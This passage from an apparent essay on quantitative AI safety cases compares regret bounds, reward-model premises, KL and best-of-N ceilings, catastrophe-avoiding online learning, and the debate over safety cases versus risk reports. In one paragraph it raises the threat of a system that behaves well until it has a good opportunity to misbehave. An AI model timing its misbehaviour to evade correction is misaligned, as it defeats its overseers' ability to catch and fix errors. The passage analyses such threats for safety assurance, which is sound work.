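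This regret differs from the regret in the reward-model premise. It adds up a system's losses relative to an aligned model over a whole deployment, provided the developer keeps retraining. The reward-model premise compares one fixed policy with the reference policy, provided the two stay close. A system can satisfy either bound and violate the other. An optimized policy that copies a badly flawed reference policy has no regret against it, but its losses relative to an aligned model keep growing. A system that learns from its mistakes may have a small total regret over a year even if it was much worse than the reference policy in its first week. A safety case that relies on a regret bound should identify which of the two it uses.

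If a few errors can do great harm, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third also fails, because retraining happens only after the errors, and if a system behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, there is nothing to correct before then. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the problem to regret guarantees in general, since most learning algorithms that have one assume that every mistake is recoverable and essentially work by trying everything.

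"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proposes treating each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and maximizing the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 per round has an average payoff only 0.001 below the maximum, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. The agent can also ask a mentor a limited number of questions, so it doesn't have to learn about irreversible mistakes by making them.

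The debate sketch has some early ideas for high-stakes settings. One is to have the system propose many candidate actions and check them before it acts. Another is that the errors human judges miss may be mostly minor. The sketch doesn't claim that either is enough, and it concludes that even the low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques. Low-stakes settings can also lead to harm. Christiano describes a world in which any large change takes thousands of small steps, and things still go badly because people can't understand the steps. A reward-model premise has the same weakness wherever the labellers can't see the harm.

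### Whether such premises are worth having

The bounds are often vacuous at the budgets developers use for ordinary preference tuning. At the 6.76 nats of Amini and colleagues' film-review model, for example, the KL ceiling would allow a harm that occurs in one in a million answers to rise to 54% of answers. No safety case could use such a figure, and better estimates of the divergence wouldn't help. This is much less of a problem for best-of-N with a small N, where the ceiling is N times the reference rate and the developer can enforce it in software.

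Another objection is false precision. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) say they know of little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results when practitioners use it. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. The objection seems fair for the 80% above if the four 95% figures are somebody's judgment. It doesn't apply to the three million clean reviews, whose confidence level follows from how the developer drew the sample. A developer can avoid most of the problem by reporting each condition with its own evidence and using the combined figure only to decide where more work would help.

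*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly finds that credible numbers are hard to get but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. Working with real systems also helps. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that his team learned more about its constraints from working with a deployed model than from detailed exercises on hypothetical future ones. Working with the deployed model changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". Trying to fill in the slots of a reward-model premise should have a similar effect, because the developer soon finds out whether anyone kept a copy of the reference policy or recorded how many checkpoints they tried.

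Feakins and colleagues are more critical of what developers leave out. In other industries, engineers first list hazards and assess the risk of each, then report the results in the safety case. Without that work, a safety case becomes what they call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. They also doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work for frontier AI. The first criticism applies particularly to bounded-regret premises, since a small $\varepsilon$ can make it seem that the developer has dealt with harm in general when the true reward counts only some kinds. Developers therefore need to list the harms first and make a separate claim for each one that matters.

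They also discuss the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which meeting a limit isn't enough if the developer could easily reduce the risk further. In the earlier table of normal scores, going from 16 draws to 4 gives up about 40% of the score gain but cuts the ceiling on harmful answers from 16 in a million to 4 in a million. If the harm is serious, a developer should probably accept that trade even when 16 in a million is within the limit.

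In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to using safety cases at all. He expects that writing one makes researchers argue that a model is safe, at a company that very likely wouldn't stop if they failed. He would rather see risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides. He also gives the main counterargument, that the burden of proof should be on developers. When evidence is scarce, "the company can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to pause, while "there is no compelling evidence of risk" sounds like a reason to go ahead. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy, the company's first risk report was 104 pages long and informs release decisions without dictating them. The commentary suggests adding a section on risks the company did not consider, which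 would also be sensible to add to any premise about a reward model.

A bounded-regret premise could go in either kind of document. Its advantage over a general argument for safety is that everyone can see if it fails, as long as the developer sets the limits before measuring. If the safety case allows five harmful answers in a million and the reference rate is at most one in a million, the developer can take at most five draws.

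Some procedures automatically withhold a safety claim when the data don't support it. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects recorded robot runs as training data and uses 200 yes-or-no safety labels to certify, at 90% confidence, that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. If the labels don't support that bound, the procedure issues no certificate. It certified the selection on four of 15 tasks. The certificate covers the training data, not the behavior of the trained robot.

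Their guarantee, like that of any procedure of this kind, limits the chance that the procedure will issue a false certificate when it assesses a system. The chance that a certificate is false once it has been issued can be higher. If a procedure with a 10% error limit certifies only one system in ten, every certificate it issues could be false. The log of abandoned runs should therefore also list every system that the procedure refused to certify.
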